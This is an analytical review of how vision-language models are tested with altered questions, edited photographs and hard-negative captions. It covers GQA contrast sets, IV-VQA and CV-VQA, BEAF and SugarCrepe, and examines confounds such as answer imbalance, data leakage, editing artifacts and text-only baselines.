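Unusual replacement objects are one possible explanation for the fall in accuracy. In the published example with the puddle, the program replaces the fence in turn with a wall, men and an elephant, and LXMERT correctly answers two of the four questions (the original and three variants). Accuracy barely changed between one, three and five replacements per question, which Bitton and colleagues take as evidence that the choice of replacement matters little. The replacements as a group could still be odder than the objects people would ask about. But an absurd object should make "no" easier to guess, and LXMERT's accuracy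 fell most on the relation template, which introduces no new object.

A change in the balance of answers is a more serious alternative explanation. If 70% of the original answers are "yes" and the edits reverse every answer, 70% of the new answers are "no". A model that says "yes" whenever it is unsure will therefore score higher on the original questions than on the altered ones.

Bitton and colleagues do not report how many answers were "yes" in each template, but the imbalance across GQA as a whole is modest. Hudson and Manning tested a rule that gives the most common answer for each narrow group of questions. It got 59% of the simple yes/no questions right and 50% of those involving "and" or "or". A model that scored 59% by only following this rule would fall to 41% when the answers were reversed, a loss of 18 points, whereas MAC lost 33 points on the relation template.

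But the questions in that template are not a random sample. The program skips questions when the graph has no relation to reverse, such as the "no" question about the pillow and the cat. Since GQA makes many of its "no" questions by naming a plausible but wrong object, this filter probably leaves mostly "yes" questions. The altered versions would then be mostly "no" questions about two objects that are both in the picture.

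A model that answers "yes" whenever it finds both objects, without checking which is on the left, could do well on such originals but would fail on the altered versions. This would explain how MAC could fall below 50%, though nobody has shown that it used this rule. It also makes the effect of the answer balance hard to separate from that of the shortcut. Either way, if a model cannot tell left from right and falls back on "yes", its high score on the originals overstates what it can do.

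### LXMERT had seen the validation questions

The remaining alternative explanation applies only to LXMERT. Tan and Bansal included GQA's training and validation questions in its pretraining data, with their answers as labels. The standard version had therefore trained on the questions that Bitton and colleagues altered, but not on the altered versions. A model that had memorized the original questions could score higher on them than on the altered ones even if it used no shortcut.

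In an appendix, Bitton and colleagues say that they repeated the pretraining without the GQA data to avoid inflated results, then fine-tuned on the training set. Accuracy on the original questions was about 5 points lower "with both models", and they saw "the same improvement" of about 10 points on the altered questions.

This leaves several things open:

- **Which LXMERT scored 83.9%.** The appendix does not say whether the main results come from the standard pretraining or the repeated one. If they come from the standard one, the cleaner model scored about 79% on the originals.
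- **What "both models" means.** MAC has no such pretraining stage, so the phrase probably refers to LXMERT with and without the extra training described below. The improvement of 10 points matches LXMERT's gain from that training, which also suggests that the main results come from the standard version.
- **How large the fall was for the cleaner model.** The appendix gives no separate accuracy on the altered questions. If it stayed at 67%, the fall shrinks from 17 points to about 12. If it dropped by 5 points as well, the fall is unchanged.

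Even without GQA, LXMERT's pretraining data would have included the photographs, because it also contained millions of captions and over a million other questions written for Visual Genome images.

On the unseen questions in GQA's test set, LXMERT scored 60.3% and MAC 54.1%, a gap of 6 points. On the originals that matched the six templates, the gap was 19 points. These questions were evidently easier for both models, but LXMERT gained far more, as it would if it had memorized some of them. This is only a rough check, and LXMERT also led MAC by 16 points on the altered questions, which it had not seen. Familiarity with the photographs or a real advantage on these templates might explain that lead.

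LXMERT's 83.9% is also higher than the 76.6% that human annotators scored on a sample of the original questions. A model can beat people here by learning patterns in the dataset, such as which colour names its annotators prefer, or by memorising answers. Individual annotators also make mistakes. On the altered questions, people scored higher, with 72.3% to LXMERT's 67.2%. Part of LXMERT's drop may come from losing its advantage in matching GQA's recorded answers, rather than from an inability to see what is in the images.

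MAC was not pretrained on the validation questions, and Bitton and colleagues also left them out of its training. It still lost 13 points, so leaked answers cannot explain the whole pattern.

### Later models on the same questions

*Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) tests six more systems on these contrast sets, including the authors' own version of LXMERT. Three are end-to-end models, single networks that map an image and question directly to an answer. The other three are neuro-symbolic systems, in which a language model turns the question into a short program, another model builds a scene graph of the image, and a fixed procedure runs the program on the graph.

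| System | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT (end-to-end) | 83.9% | 66.5% |
| ViLBERT (end-to-end) | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| VinVL (end-to-end) | 89.1% | 73.3% |
| Neuro-symbolic, with BART | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| Neuro-symbolic, with GPT-2 | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Neuro-symbolic, with T5 | 74.3% | 74.1% |

The end-to-end models scored 15 to 17 points lower on the altered questions than on the originals. VinVL, the newest of them, outscored the others on both sets but lost about as much. The neuro-symbolic systems lost almost nothing. They scored lower on the original questions, but the one with T5 slightly outscored VinVL on the altered ones.

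This is evidence against the idea that the altered questions are simply harder. If their grammar were clumsy enough to matter, the language models should have written worse programs for them. But when Zhu and colleagues gave the T5 system annotated scene graphs instead of generated ones, it scored 85.1% on the original questions and 85.0% on the altered ones, so its programs were about equally good for both. If the replacement objects were much harder to detect, the systems using generated graphs should also have lost accuracy.

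The comparison favours the neuro-symbolic systems in one respect, because they compute answers from scene graphs, as Bitton and colleagues did to produce the reference answers. If a system's generated graph omits the same inconspicuous couch that the annotators missed, its "no" is marked correct, though a person looking at the photograph would reject it.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the end-to-end models had learned spurious correlations and too often kept the same answer when a question's meaning changed. The results fit that view, but they don't settle whether leaked answers affected the scores, because Zhu and colleagues followed the fine-tuning recipe in each model's own paper, and LXMERT's recipe for GQA includes the validation questions. The models also date from 2019 to 2021, so their scores are weak evidence about the much larger systems that have replaced them.

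### Training on altered questions

Bitton and colleagues then added about 80,000 altered questions to GQA's training set and trained both models again.

| Model | Training questions | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | GQA only | 64.9% | 51.5% |
| MAC | GQA and altered questions | 64.4% | 68.4% |
| LXMERT | GQA only | 83.9% | 67.2% |
| LXMERT | GQA and altered questions | 82.6% | 77.2% |

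MAC gained 17 points on the altered questions and lost half a point on the originals, while LXMERT gained 10 and lost 1.3. The gains did not come from more training data, since the results were very similar when Bitton and colleagues removed an equal number of ordinary training questions.

The experiment borrows an idea from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, in which Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) fine-tuned language models on a small number of the items the models had been failing on. If the model recovers on those items and keeps its accuracy on the originals, the original training data probably lacked variety. If nothing changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. If accuracy on the originals drops, the two sets differ in some systematic way, such as their balance of answers or the artifacts they contain.

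By that scheme, MAC's result points to a shortage of certain examples in GQA. The same network could answer the altered questions after training on similar ones, so its design did not cause the earlier errors. GQA may contain too few pairs of questions that differ by a word and have opposite answers to teach models to attend to every word. The same kind of training closed about two-thirds of LXMERT's performance gap, so a weakness in the model or memory of the original answers is a more plausible explanation for its remaining errors than for MAC's result.

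The models may instead have learned how the program alters questions. The same six templates and replacement rules produced the altered questions for both training and testing. Any regularity in those questions, such as a surplus of "no" answers in one template or a telltale grammatical error, would help on the test even if the models made no better use of the image.

Liu and colleagues found a case of this in a set of sentence pairs meant to test reasoning about numbers. One model closed its performance gap completely after training on 100 examples, far too few to learn arithmetic from. Three simple rules could solve over 80% of the set. For instance, 35% of the items contained "more than" or "less than" in their second sentence, and 95% of those had the same label. The model's accuracy on the original data also dropped substantially, a warning sign almost absent from the GQA results.

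The amount of new data also differed greatly. Liu and colleagues closed over 90% of some gaps with 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the original training data. Bitton and colleagues' altered questions made up nearly 8% of the new training set. That is enough to teach a model a skill, but also enough to teach it the patterns in how the program altered the questions.

After retraining, MAC scored 4 points higher on the altered questions than on the originals, which favours the second reading. A model that had only learned to read questions more carefully should do about equally well on both. The altered set contains a larger share of "Do you see X or Y?" questions, on which MAC is strong, but judging by its earlier scores on each template, this accounts for only a little over 1 point of the gap.

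Training a text-only model on the altered questions would show how much of the gain is possible without the image. Testing the retrained models on questions that people altered by hand, in ways the program does not use, would show whether the gain carries over to them. Bitton and colleagues report neither test, and they give no consistency scores for the retrained models.

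## Removing objects from photographs

*Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019) changes the photograph and keeps the question, the reverse of what Bitton and colleagues did. A program erases an object from the photograph and fills the gap, and the model then answers the original question again. In one test, IV-VQA (for "invariant"), the program erases an object that the question does not concern, such as the person beside a surfboard when the question is about the board's colour. This edit is label-preserving, so the model's answer should stay the same. In the other test, CV-VQA ("covariant"), the program erases one of the objects that the model has to count, so the answer should fall by one.

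A text-only model never receives the edited image, so it would repeat its original answer. This would make it perfectly stable on IV-VQA and always wrong on CV-VQA. IV-VQA therefore cannot detect a language prior, but it can detect dependence on the wrong part of the image. In one published example, the models recognise a kitchen only after the program has erased a bowl.

### Choosing and erasing an object

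The questions come from VQA v2 and the photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators outlined the objects belonging to 80 categories. For IV-VQA, the program works as follows:

1. It keeps only questions to which all ten annotators gave the same answer.
2. It maps the words of the question and answer to COCO categories, using a hand-made list. "Man", "he" and "biker" all count as "person", and "food" or "fruit" counts as a mention of "donut".
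3. It takes the categories present in the image and discards those that the question or answer mentions. The rest are candidates for removal.
4. It rejects a candidate whose largest instance covers 10% or more of the image, because filling large gaps distorts the picture.
5. It rejects a candidate that covers 10% or more of the area of an object mentioned in the question or answer.
6. It erases every instance of the chosen category and fills the gaps with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained alongside a second network that classifies images as real or generated.

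The test portion has 108,239 edited items, made from about 45,000 questions. For another 18,143 questions, the program found nothing it could remove.

Step 3 assumes that an object nobody mentions is irrelevant, which is not always true. In another example, the program erases the ball from a soccer field, and all three models change their answer to "tennis". A ball is fair evidence of which sport people are playing, so the edited photograph supports the original answer less well, although that answer is still correct. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless fault the models for not considering the field and the players.

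### How often the answers changed

The three models represent different designs of the time. CNN+LSTM encodes the image and the question separately and feeds both to a classifier. SAAA also weights parts of the image according to the question. SNMN breaks the question into sub-tasks and has a module for each. All three were trained only on VQA v2's training questions, so leaked answers, which might explain LXMERT's results, are not a concern.

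| IV-VQA | CNN+LSTM | SAAA | SNMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original questions | 60.21% | 70.26% | 66.04% |
| Answer changed after the edit | 17.89% | 7.85% | 6.52% |
| Right to wrong | 7.44% | 3.47% | 2.85% |
| Wrong to right | 6.93% | 2.79% | 2.55% |
| One wrong answer to another | 3.53% | 1.58% | 1.12% |

SAAA was the most accurate model, but SNMN changed its answers least often. A stable model is not necessarily accurate, because it can be consistently wrong. A model that always answered "yes" would be perfectly stable, and one that relied mostly on the question would rarely change its answers when the image was edited.

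The ranking also depended on how SNMN was trained. For a later experiment, Agarwal and colleagues retrained it with a lower learning rate. Its accuracy rose to 67.7%, but its flip rate on edits with no overlap also rose, from 6.4% to 8.1%. SAAA's flip rate on those edits was 7.5%, so SAAA was then both the most accurate and the most stable of the three.

Newer models give better evidence that higher accuracy does not bring stability. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted, cropped, rotated and scaled images or laid text over them. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the 2-billion version (65.4% against 61.7%), but at least one of these changes altered its answer for 47.6% of images, compared with 37.6% for the smaller model. The 12-billion version of Gemma-3 was likewise more accurate but less stable than the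 4-billion version.

### Whether the answers were still correct

Faulty edits could explain some of the models' changed answers. To check, Agarwal and colleagues sampled 4,960 of the 27,621 edited items on which at least one model had changed its answer, covering 65 types of question. Three people judged whether the expected answer to each question was correct for the edited image. Individually they accepted 95% to 98% of the answers, and all three accepted 91.3%. At least one person rejected the answer in about 4% of cases, and at least one called it ambiguous in about 6%.

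Sampling from the flipped items was sound because errors there would distort the flip rate most. If 9% of flips came from doubtful items, CNN+LSTM's rate would fall only from 17.9% to about 16.3%. However, the check was easier than Bitton and colleagues' because people judged an answer they were shown instead of giving their own. It also did not test whether a model could distinguish the filled patches from natural ones.

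### The 1-in-3,000 argument

Agarwal and colleagues put particular weight on the flips from wrong to right. The models choose among 3,000 possible answers, and CNN+LSTM was wrong on 39.8% of the original questions. If the edit merely disturbed its predictions at random, they argue, it would land on the correct answer once in 3,000 times, and wrong-to-right flips would make up

39.8% × 1/3,000 ≈ 0.013%

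of all cases. The actual figure was 6.93%, about 500 times higher. They conclude that in these cases the model had been basing its wrong answer on the removed object.

The calculation assumes that a disturbed model is equally likely to give any of the 3,000 answers, but the question narrows the choice. A model asked whether there is a cat in the picture will almost always answer "yes" or "no", so if it changes a wrong "yes", it will almost certainly give the correct "no". For an open question, the correct answer may well have been the model's second-ranked answer.

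The table of flips fits this better than it fits an even spread. When CNN+LSTM changed a wrong answer, its new answer was correct 66% of the time (6.93 out of 10.46). The share was 64% for SAAA and 69% for SNMN. A model that scored two answers almost equally, one of them correct, would produce shares like these whether the removed object or some other change to the pixels caused the flip.

### Unstable predictions and traces of editing

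Suppose a model is so undecided about an item that any small disturbance amounts to drawing its answer again, with probability *p* of being right. The original and edited images are then two independent draws:

P(right, then wrong) = *p*(1 − *p*)

P(wrong, then right) = (1 − *p*)*p*

The two are equal for every value of *p*, so instability alone would produce about as many corrections as new errors. In the IV-VQA results, new errors exceed corrections by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, so removing the objects barely changed overall accuracy. Reliance on the removed objects could produce the same balance if they helped the models about as often as they misled them, so the direction of the flips doesn't show which explanation is right.

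Edits that remove nothing also turn right answers wrong about as often as they turn wrong answers right. When Wani and colleagues shifted images slightly, Qwen3-VL-2B went from right to wrong in 694 of 27,944 cases (2.5%) and from wrong to right in 618 (2.2%), close to SNMN's 2.9% and 2.6%. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that 4% to 9% of mildly altered copies changed the answers of five open models. Shifts of up to 16 pixels changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Moving one picture two pixels to the left changed a model's answer about whether it showed two monarch butterflies.

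None of these models are the ones from 2019, so their results are not a baseline for the 2019 models. Still, flip rates of 6.5% and 7.9% would be unremarkable even if the program had removed nothing, though CNN+LSTM's 17.9% is harder to dismiss.

A filled patch can also leave traces that affect a model even when people do not notice them. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language? (2026)* reports that when a captioning model described damaged images that a generator had reconstructed, caption quality varied with the fidelity of the reconstruction.

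After the GAN edits, CNN+LSTM's right-to-wrong rate was about 7% when the removed object covered less than 1% of the image and 8.7% when it covered 9% to 10%. This is weak evidence that traces of editing were not the main cause, since a patch roughly ten times larger should probably have raised the rate more.

A control edit would separate the explanations. The same generator would erase and refill a patch of plain background equal in size and shape to the removed object. This edit disturbs the prediction and leaves traces but removes nothing of interest, so any additional flips when the object itself is removed would be due to its absence. Shifting the original image by a few pixels would show how unstable the predictions are without any traces. Agarwal and colleagues report neither control.

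### A control with a current editor

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models (2026)* includes a similar control. The task is to decide whether a sentence follows from a photograph, contradicts it or does neither. The image editor Qwen-Image-Edit processed 500 items twice, once with an instruction to remove an object and once with an instruction to preserve everything. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B then changed its answer.

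| | Nothing removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers, then explains | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Model reasons step by step, then answers | 8.0% | 13.8% |

Removal added 5.8 points to the flip rate in both settings, so editing traces and instability do not explain all of the flips. But the flip rate without removal was 38% of the rate with removal in the first setting and 58% in the second. Some of the extra flips were also correct, because the program chose objects without considering the sentence, and removing one could change the right answer.

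To get closer to IV-VQA's question, the researchers had another language model sort the removed objects into relevant and irrelevant ones. They measured the effect by how far the model's probabilities for the three answers moved:

shift = ½ Σ |*p* − *p′*|

Here *p* and *p′* are an answer's probabilities before and after the edit, and the shift runs from 0 (no change) to 1. Removing an irrelevant object produced an average shift of about 0.053 when the model answered first and 0.119 when it reasoned first. When the editor removed nothing, the shifts were still 0.035 and 0.079, about two-thirds of the apparent effect of irrelevant objects.

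The comparison is rough because the removals of irrelevant objects come from a larger set of items than the control, and because erasing an object may leave more traces than copying an image. The remaining third is therefore an uncertain estimate of how much the model relied on irrelevant objects.

### Counting one object fewer

For CV-VQA, Agarwal and colleagues selected questions containing "many" or "number of" and kept those where the number of outlined objects matched the annotators' answer. The erased object had to cover less than 10% of the image and could not overlap with any other object being counted. This gave 3,743 edited test items.

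A model passes an item only if its second answer is exactly one less than its first. The paper calls every failure a "flip", even when the model answers "3" both times.

| CV-VQA | CNN+LSTM | SAAA | SNMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original questions | 39.38% | 49.90% | 47.95% |
| Failed the count test | 81.41% | 78.44% | 78.92% |
| Right to wrong | 28.69% | 31.66% | 32.35% |
| Wrong to right | 20.57% | 25.38% | 23.51% |
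| Wrong both times | 32.14% | 21.40% | 23.06% |

The paper interprets these figures as meaning that models which counted *n* objects correctly failed to count *n* − 1 in more than 75% of cases. But most of the failures started with a wrong count. The table does allow a lower limit for the items that started with a correct one. SAAA passed 21.56% of the items, so it cannot have been right both times more often than that. Its failure rate after a correct first count was therefore at least

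31.66 ÷ (31.66 + 21.56) ≈ 59%

The same calculation gives about 61% for each of the other two models. Ordinary instability is unlikely to explain failures on this scale, because the models fine-tuned on ordinary questions changed their answers to counting questions in only 13% to 21% of cases on IV-VQA, where the count should not change. However, some CV-VQA labels may be wrong, since the human check covered only IV-VQA.

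Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the wrong-to-right cases show that counting becomes easier once a spurious correlation is removed. A simpler explanation may be that the model's answer stays the same while the correct answer changes. For example, a model that always answers "2" is wrong about a picture of three giraffes and right once the program erases one. Guessing "2" is a reasonable shortcut because it was so often the correct answer to "How many" questions in the original VQA data.

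### Training on edited images

Agarwal and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on original questions, with or without the edited IV-VQA images. Adding the edited images reduced flips only slightly, from 17.2% to 16.1% for CNN+LSTM, from 7.5% to 7.1% for SAAA and from 8.1% to 7.7% for SNMN. SAAA's accuracy fell by a point, while that of the other two stayed the same or rose slightly. Training on one type of question at a time sometimes worked better. For questions beginning "Is this a", CNN+LSTM's flip rate fell from 12.7% to 9.8%.

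The gains on counting were much larger:

| Share failing CV-VQA after fine-tuning on | CNN+LSTM | SAAA | SNMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 83.8% | 77.7% | 73.1% |
| Original and CV-VQA images | 50.7% | 45.9% | 44.2% |
| Original, CV-VQA and IV-VQA images | 59.6% | 52.7% | 51.9% |

The paper's text gives SNMN's starting rate as 77.1% instead of 73.1%, but the improvement is large either way. Accuracy on the original counting questions fell by 0.6 to 1.6 points with CV-VQA images alone and hardly changed with both kinds of images.

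The models may have learned to count better, but they may also have learned a generation artifact. In the CV-VQA training data, a filled patch always means that the correct count is one lower than for the original photograph, so a model that could detect the patch could learn to subtract one. IV-VQA images break this link because they contain patches but their counts stay the same. Adding them made the models fail more often, which could mean that part of the gain came from detecting patches or that the additional images diluted the counting examples. Refilling a patch of background in ordinary counting images would test whether a model had learned the artifact, since it would then count one too few.

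### Removal tests since 2024

In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) tested six models on both removed and untouched objects. They made 1,727 edited images from 500 COCO photographs and asked the models whether particular objects were present. People reviewed and retouched the edits, because a leftover shadow or the tip of a cat's tail could reveal what had been there. For untouched objects, the models switched between a correct and a wrong answer in 5% to 7% of cases. For removed objects, they were right both before and after the edit in only 11% to 53% of cases.

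A stability score is not enough by itself, as the results for InstructBLIP-13B show. It was slightly more stable on untouched objects than LLaVA-v1.5-13B, the other model of its size. But in 84% of cases it answered that an object was present both before and after the object was removed.

*See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the BEAF test with newer models. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 82.1% of the questions about removed objects, and InternVL3.5-8B answered 61.9%. The 2024 models had scored between 15% and 68% on the edited images, so of these two newer models, only Qwen3-VL-8B beat the best earlier score.

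Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, compared models with people by removing objects from 307 scenes with the image editor Nano Banana 2 and measuring how much the descriptions changed. Nineteen models agreed with people on the most important object in 57% to 65% of scenes, while two groups of people agreed in 73%. The models gave more weight to an object's size than people did, and less to whether it was a person. Wen and colleagues report that further checks ruled out editing artifacts as the cause of the gap.

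Some newer tests alter parts of objects, so their images also conflict with general knowledge. For example, *CounterCount* (2026) changes the number of legs, and *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) erases essential parts.

Ding and colleagues also asked their models to draw a box around each object they were asked about. The models sometimes drew a box where a removed object had been, which the researchers call a "ghost box". When the models then received that box along with the question, they answered "yes" every time. Ghost boxes do not show whether the models responded to traces of the edit or to the surrounding scene.

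The models' written reasoning suggests more clearly that they use the rest of the scene to infer which objects are present. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason before answering lowered its accuracy on part of BEAF from 84.1% to 79.7%, and most of the new errors concerned removed objects. In one case, the model concluded that a horse was present because the picture showed a mounted police officer.

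## Altered captions, and text-only models that pass the tests

With Bitton and colleagues' altered questions and Agarwal and colleagues' edited photographs, a model receives one version of an item at a time. In tests with altered captions, it usually receives the original and altered captions together and has to pick the original. If the alteration leaves any trace in the text, a model can use it to pick the original without the image.

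### Matching a caption to a photograph

In the caption-matching task, a model receives a photograph and two or more captions, only one of which is true. The others are hard negatives, meaning wrong captions that differ only slightly from the right one. The model scores how well each caption matches the photograph, and its answer is correct if the true caption scores highest. Guessing is right 50% of the time with two captions, 20% with five and 16.7% with six.

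Most of the models in these experiments are versions of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the matching score is the similarity of the two lists. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs to give high scores to matching images and texts.

A model trained this way may only check which words fit the photograph and ignore their order. Ordinary tests would not reveal this. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30k, and most models still matched captions to images almost as well as before. Among thousands of unrelated photographs, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find the right one. Word order matters only if a wrong caption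 uses nearly the same words, and programs can write such captions in large numbers.

### Hard negatives made by rule

Three benchmarks from 2022 generate their hard negatives by rule. The simplest rule replaces one word or phrase in the caption. *VL-CheckList* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies it to objects, attributes and relations. In the caption for a photograph of a black bear holding a stick, "black" becomes "red", "a stick" becomes "an apple", or "holding" becomes "throwing". A program samples the replacements at random, using a threshold for similarity of meaning, and Zhao and colleagues corrected some unsuitable pairs by hand.

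Yuksekgonul and colleagues' benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), rearranges words instead of replacing them. Its 23,937 relation items swap the two objects, so that "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". BLIP, a vision-language model that can also write captions, chose the swapped version with 81% probability. Another 28,748 items swap attributes, turning "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open cat and the crouched door". The order items pair a COCO or Flickr30k caption with four scrambled versions, such as "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair".

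*CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2022) altered captions by replacing words, swapping them or inserting a negation. It also generated the true captions automatically. A program collected 4 to 12 connected elements from a Visual Genome scene graph by random walk. A template turned the smallest collections into captions, and the language model GPT-3 wrote captions for the rest.

Replacing a word can leave a caption true. If a dog is white and furry but the annotators recorded only "white", changing "white" to "furry" produces another correct caption. Ma and colleagues reduced this risk by using the lexical database WordNet to choose either an antonym or a word from the same broad category.

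An absurd caption such as "The grass is eating the horse" is false of practically every photograph, so nobody has to check it against the image, but a model can reject it without the image for the same reason. Plausible alterations require a model to use the image, but they are also more likely to be true, as Neuhaus and Hein found with the objects in POPE.

### Text-only scorers against CLIP

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, measured how well a model could pick the correct caption without seeing the image. They used two text-only scorers. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is as common sense, and the other estimates how grammatical it is. Each scorer picked the caption it rated highest. Hsieh and colleagues compared the scorers with 17 CLIP models on ten tasks from the three benchmarks.

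| Task | Guessing | Best of 17 CLIP models | Plausibility scorer | Grammar scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50% | 87.9% | 82.5% | 58.0% |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 50% | 70.4% | 74.0% | 52.4% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50% | 77.0% | 85.7% | 68.5% |
| ARO, relations | 50% | 53.9% | 61.7% | 59.6% |
| ARO, attributes | 50% | 63.4% | 82.6% | 58.4% |
| ARO, COCO order | 20% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 74.3% |
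| ARO, Flickr30k order | 20% | 52.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| CREPE, replacement | 16.7% | 27.6% | 43.7% | 18.2% |
| CREPE, swap | 16.7% | 32.7% | 70.8% | 50.9% |
| CREPE, negation | 16.7% | 31.3% | 66.2% | 9.8% |

The text-only scorers beat the best CLIP model on nine of the ten tasks, and the plausibility scorer alone beat it on all nine. On the tenth, VL-CheckList's object task, the best CLIP model led by 5 points.

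Ordinary language models did even better on ARO. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) had the language model OPT choose the most likely caption. It was right on about 98% of the order items, 85% of the relation items and 80% of the attribute items.

These results make a high score on such a benchmark hard to interpret, because a model could have achieved it from the text alone. They cast much less doubt on a low score. CLIP could have rejected "the grass is eating the horse" based on either the photograph or the absurdity of the sentence, and it did neither reliably. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' finding that CLIP takes little account of word order therefore stands. Any later improvement on ARO needs checking, however, since a model can improve there by learning what ordinary captions sound like.

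### Repairing the captions: SugarCrepe

Hsieh and colleagues then built a replacement, SugarCrepe, from COCO photographs and their human-written captions. Each of its 7,512 items has one true caption and one hard negative.

Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write the hard negatives, giving it a few examples and telling it to keep the captions fluent and logical. It replaced an object, attribute or relation, swapped two objects or attributes, or added a new object or attribute. For "A man is in a kitchen making pizzas", it might replace "man" with "woman". They left out scrambled captions, which are almost never fluent, and negations, which a model can spot by the word "no" or "not".

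People then checked the hard negatives against the photographs and removed any that were true. For example, if a photograph shows a man and a child on a sofa, replacing "child" with "girl" may still give a correct caption.

The last stage, adversarial refinement, removes items until the two text-only scorers can do no better than guess. For each item, the program calculates how much each scorer prefers the true caption:

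*g*₁ = plausibility(true caption) − plausibility(hard negative)

*g*₂ = grammar(true caption) − grammar(hard negative)

Both gaps lie between −1 and 1, and a positive gap means the scorer picks the right caption. The program places every item on a grid with *g*₁ on one axis and *g*₂ on the other. It pairs each cell with the one opposite it across the centre, then removes items at random from the fuller cell until both hold the same number.

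Suppose there are 100 items and the grid has only four cells:

| Caption with the higher score | Items before | Items kept |
|---|---|---|
| True caption on both | 50 | 10 |
| Hard negative on both | 10 | 10 |
| True caption on plausibility, hard negative on grammar | 25 | 15 |
| Hard negative on plausibility, true caption on grammar | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

Before refinement, the plausibility scorer is right on 75 of the 100 items and the grammar scorer on 65. After refinement, 50 items remain, and each scorer is right on 25 of them.

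Four cells would not be enough in practice, because a model could add the two gaps. If *g*₁ = 0.8 and *g*₂ = −0.1 for the 15 items in the third row, and *g*₁ = −0.1 and *g*₂ = 0.8 for the 15 in the fourth, the sum is 0.7 for all 30. Choosing captions by this sum would be right for all 30 and for 80% of items overall. Hsieh and colleagues prevented this by using a grid of 100 by 100 cells. An item at (0.8, −0.1) can then stay only if another is close to (−0.8, 0.1), where the sum is about −0.7 and picks the wrong caption.

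On the finished benchmark, the plausibility scorer gets 49% to 50% on each type of item, and the grammar scorer gets 50%. People score 97% to 100%. The CLIP models come close to people on replaced objects, scoring up to 96.9%, but none scores above 67.5% on swapped objects or 75% on swapped attributes.

### Gains that shrank on the new captions

To address CLIP's weakness with word order, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had also fine-tuned it on COCO with a rearranged version of each caption as a hard negative. The resulting model, NegCLIP, raised accuracy from 46% to 86% on ARO's COCO order items and from 59% to 91% on the Flickr30k ones.

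Hsieh and colleagues repeated this kind of training with hard negatives from CREPE's program, then tested the models on rule-made captions and SugarCrepe. Training on replacements raised accuracy on rule-made replacements from 77.1% to 94.5%, almost the human score of 95.3%. On SugarCrepe's replacements, accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 88.3%, closing a quarter of the gap to the human score. Training on swaps raised accuracy by 26 points on rule-made swaps and 5 points on SugarCrepe's.

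They conclude that the models had mostly learned to recognise the artifacts. The results for negation support this. A model trained on negated captions scored 99.5% on that type but did no better than before on rule-made replacements and swaps. It could have reached that score by rejecting every caption with "no" or "not" in it.

The evidence is less direct for the other types. A model could have learned to use the photograph only for the changes that CREPE's program makes, and not for ChatGPT's. The same doubt applies to Bitton and colleagues' retrained models. Scoring the captions with a blank image would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that recognises artifacts in the wording should do nearly as well without the photograph.

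### Text-only models on the repaired benchmark

Refinement guarantees that two particular scorers fail on SugarCrepe, but other text-only models may still succeed. Lin and colleagues had already found signs of this in 2023. Using BLIP to calculate how likely it was to write each caption for an image, they picked the likeliest. With *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on standing for the words or word pieces (tokens) of a caption *t*, its probability for an image *i* is

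P(*t* | *i*) = P(*t*₁ | *i*) × P(*t*₂ | *t*₁, *i*) × P(*t*₃ | *t*₁, *t*₂, *i*) × …

In practice, they averaged the logarithms of these factors so that long captions were not at a disadvantage. To measure how much the text alone contributed, they replaced the photograph with random noise and estimated the caption's general probability, P(*t*). They also divided the caption's probability given the photograph by P(*t*), which favours captions that the photograph makes more likely.

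| | Guessing | Noise instead of the photograph | With the photograph | With the photograph, divided by P(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, COCO order | 20% | 98.6% | 99.4% | 32.4% |
| ARO, relations | 50% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 68.1% |
| ARO, attributes | 50% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced | 50% | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.2% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped | 50% | 77.1% | 91.0% | 85.5% |
| SugarCrepe, added | 50% | 70.9% | 91.0% | 85.9% |

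On ARO's relation items, BLIP scored only 1.5 points higher with the photograph than with noise. On SugarCrepe, the difference was 14 to 20 points, so the new captions make the image matter more. But BLIP still scored 71% to 77% with noise, far above chance. The last column is an imperfect measure of the photograph's contribution, because P(*t*) is an estimate and dividing by it can favour rare captions too strongly.

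Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, surveyed 17 benchmarks of this general kind and tested text-only models on many of them. One was the language model LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters, which they scored in two ways. For a caption *C* with *n* tokens, the total log-likelihood is

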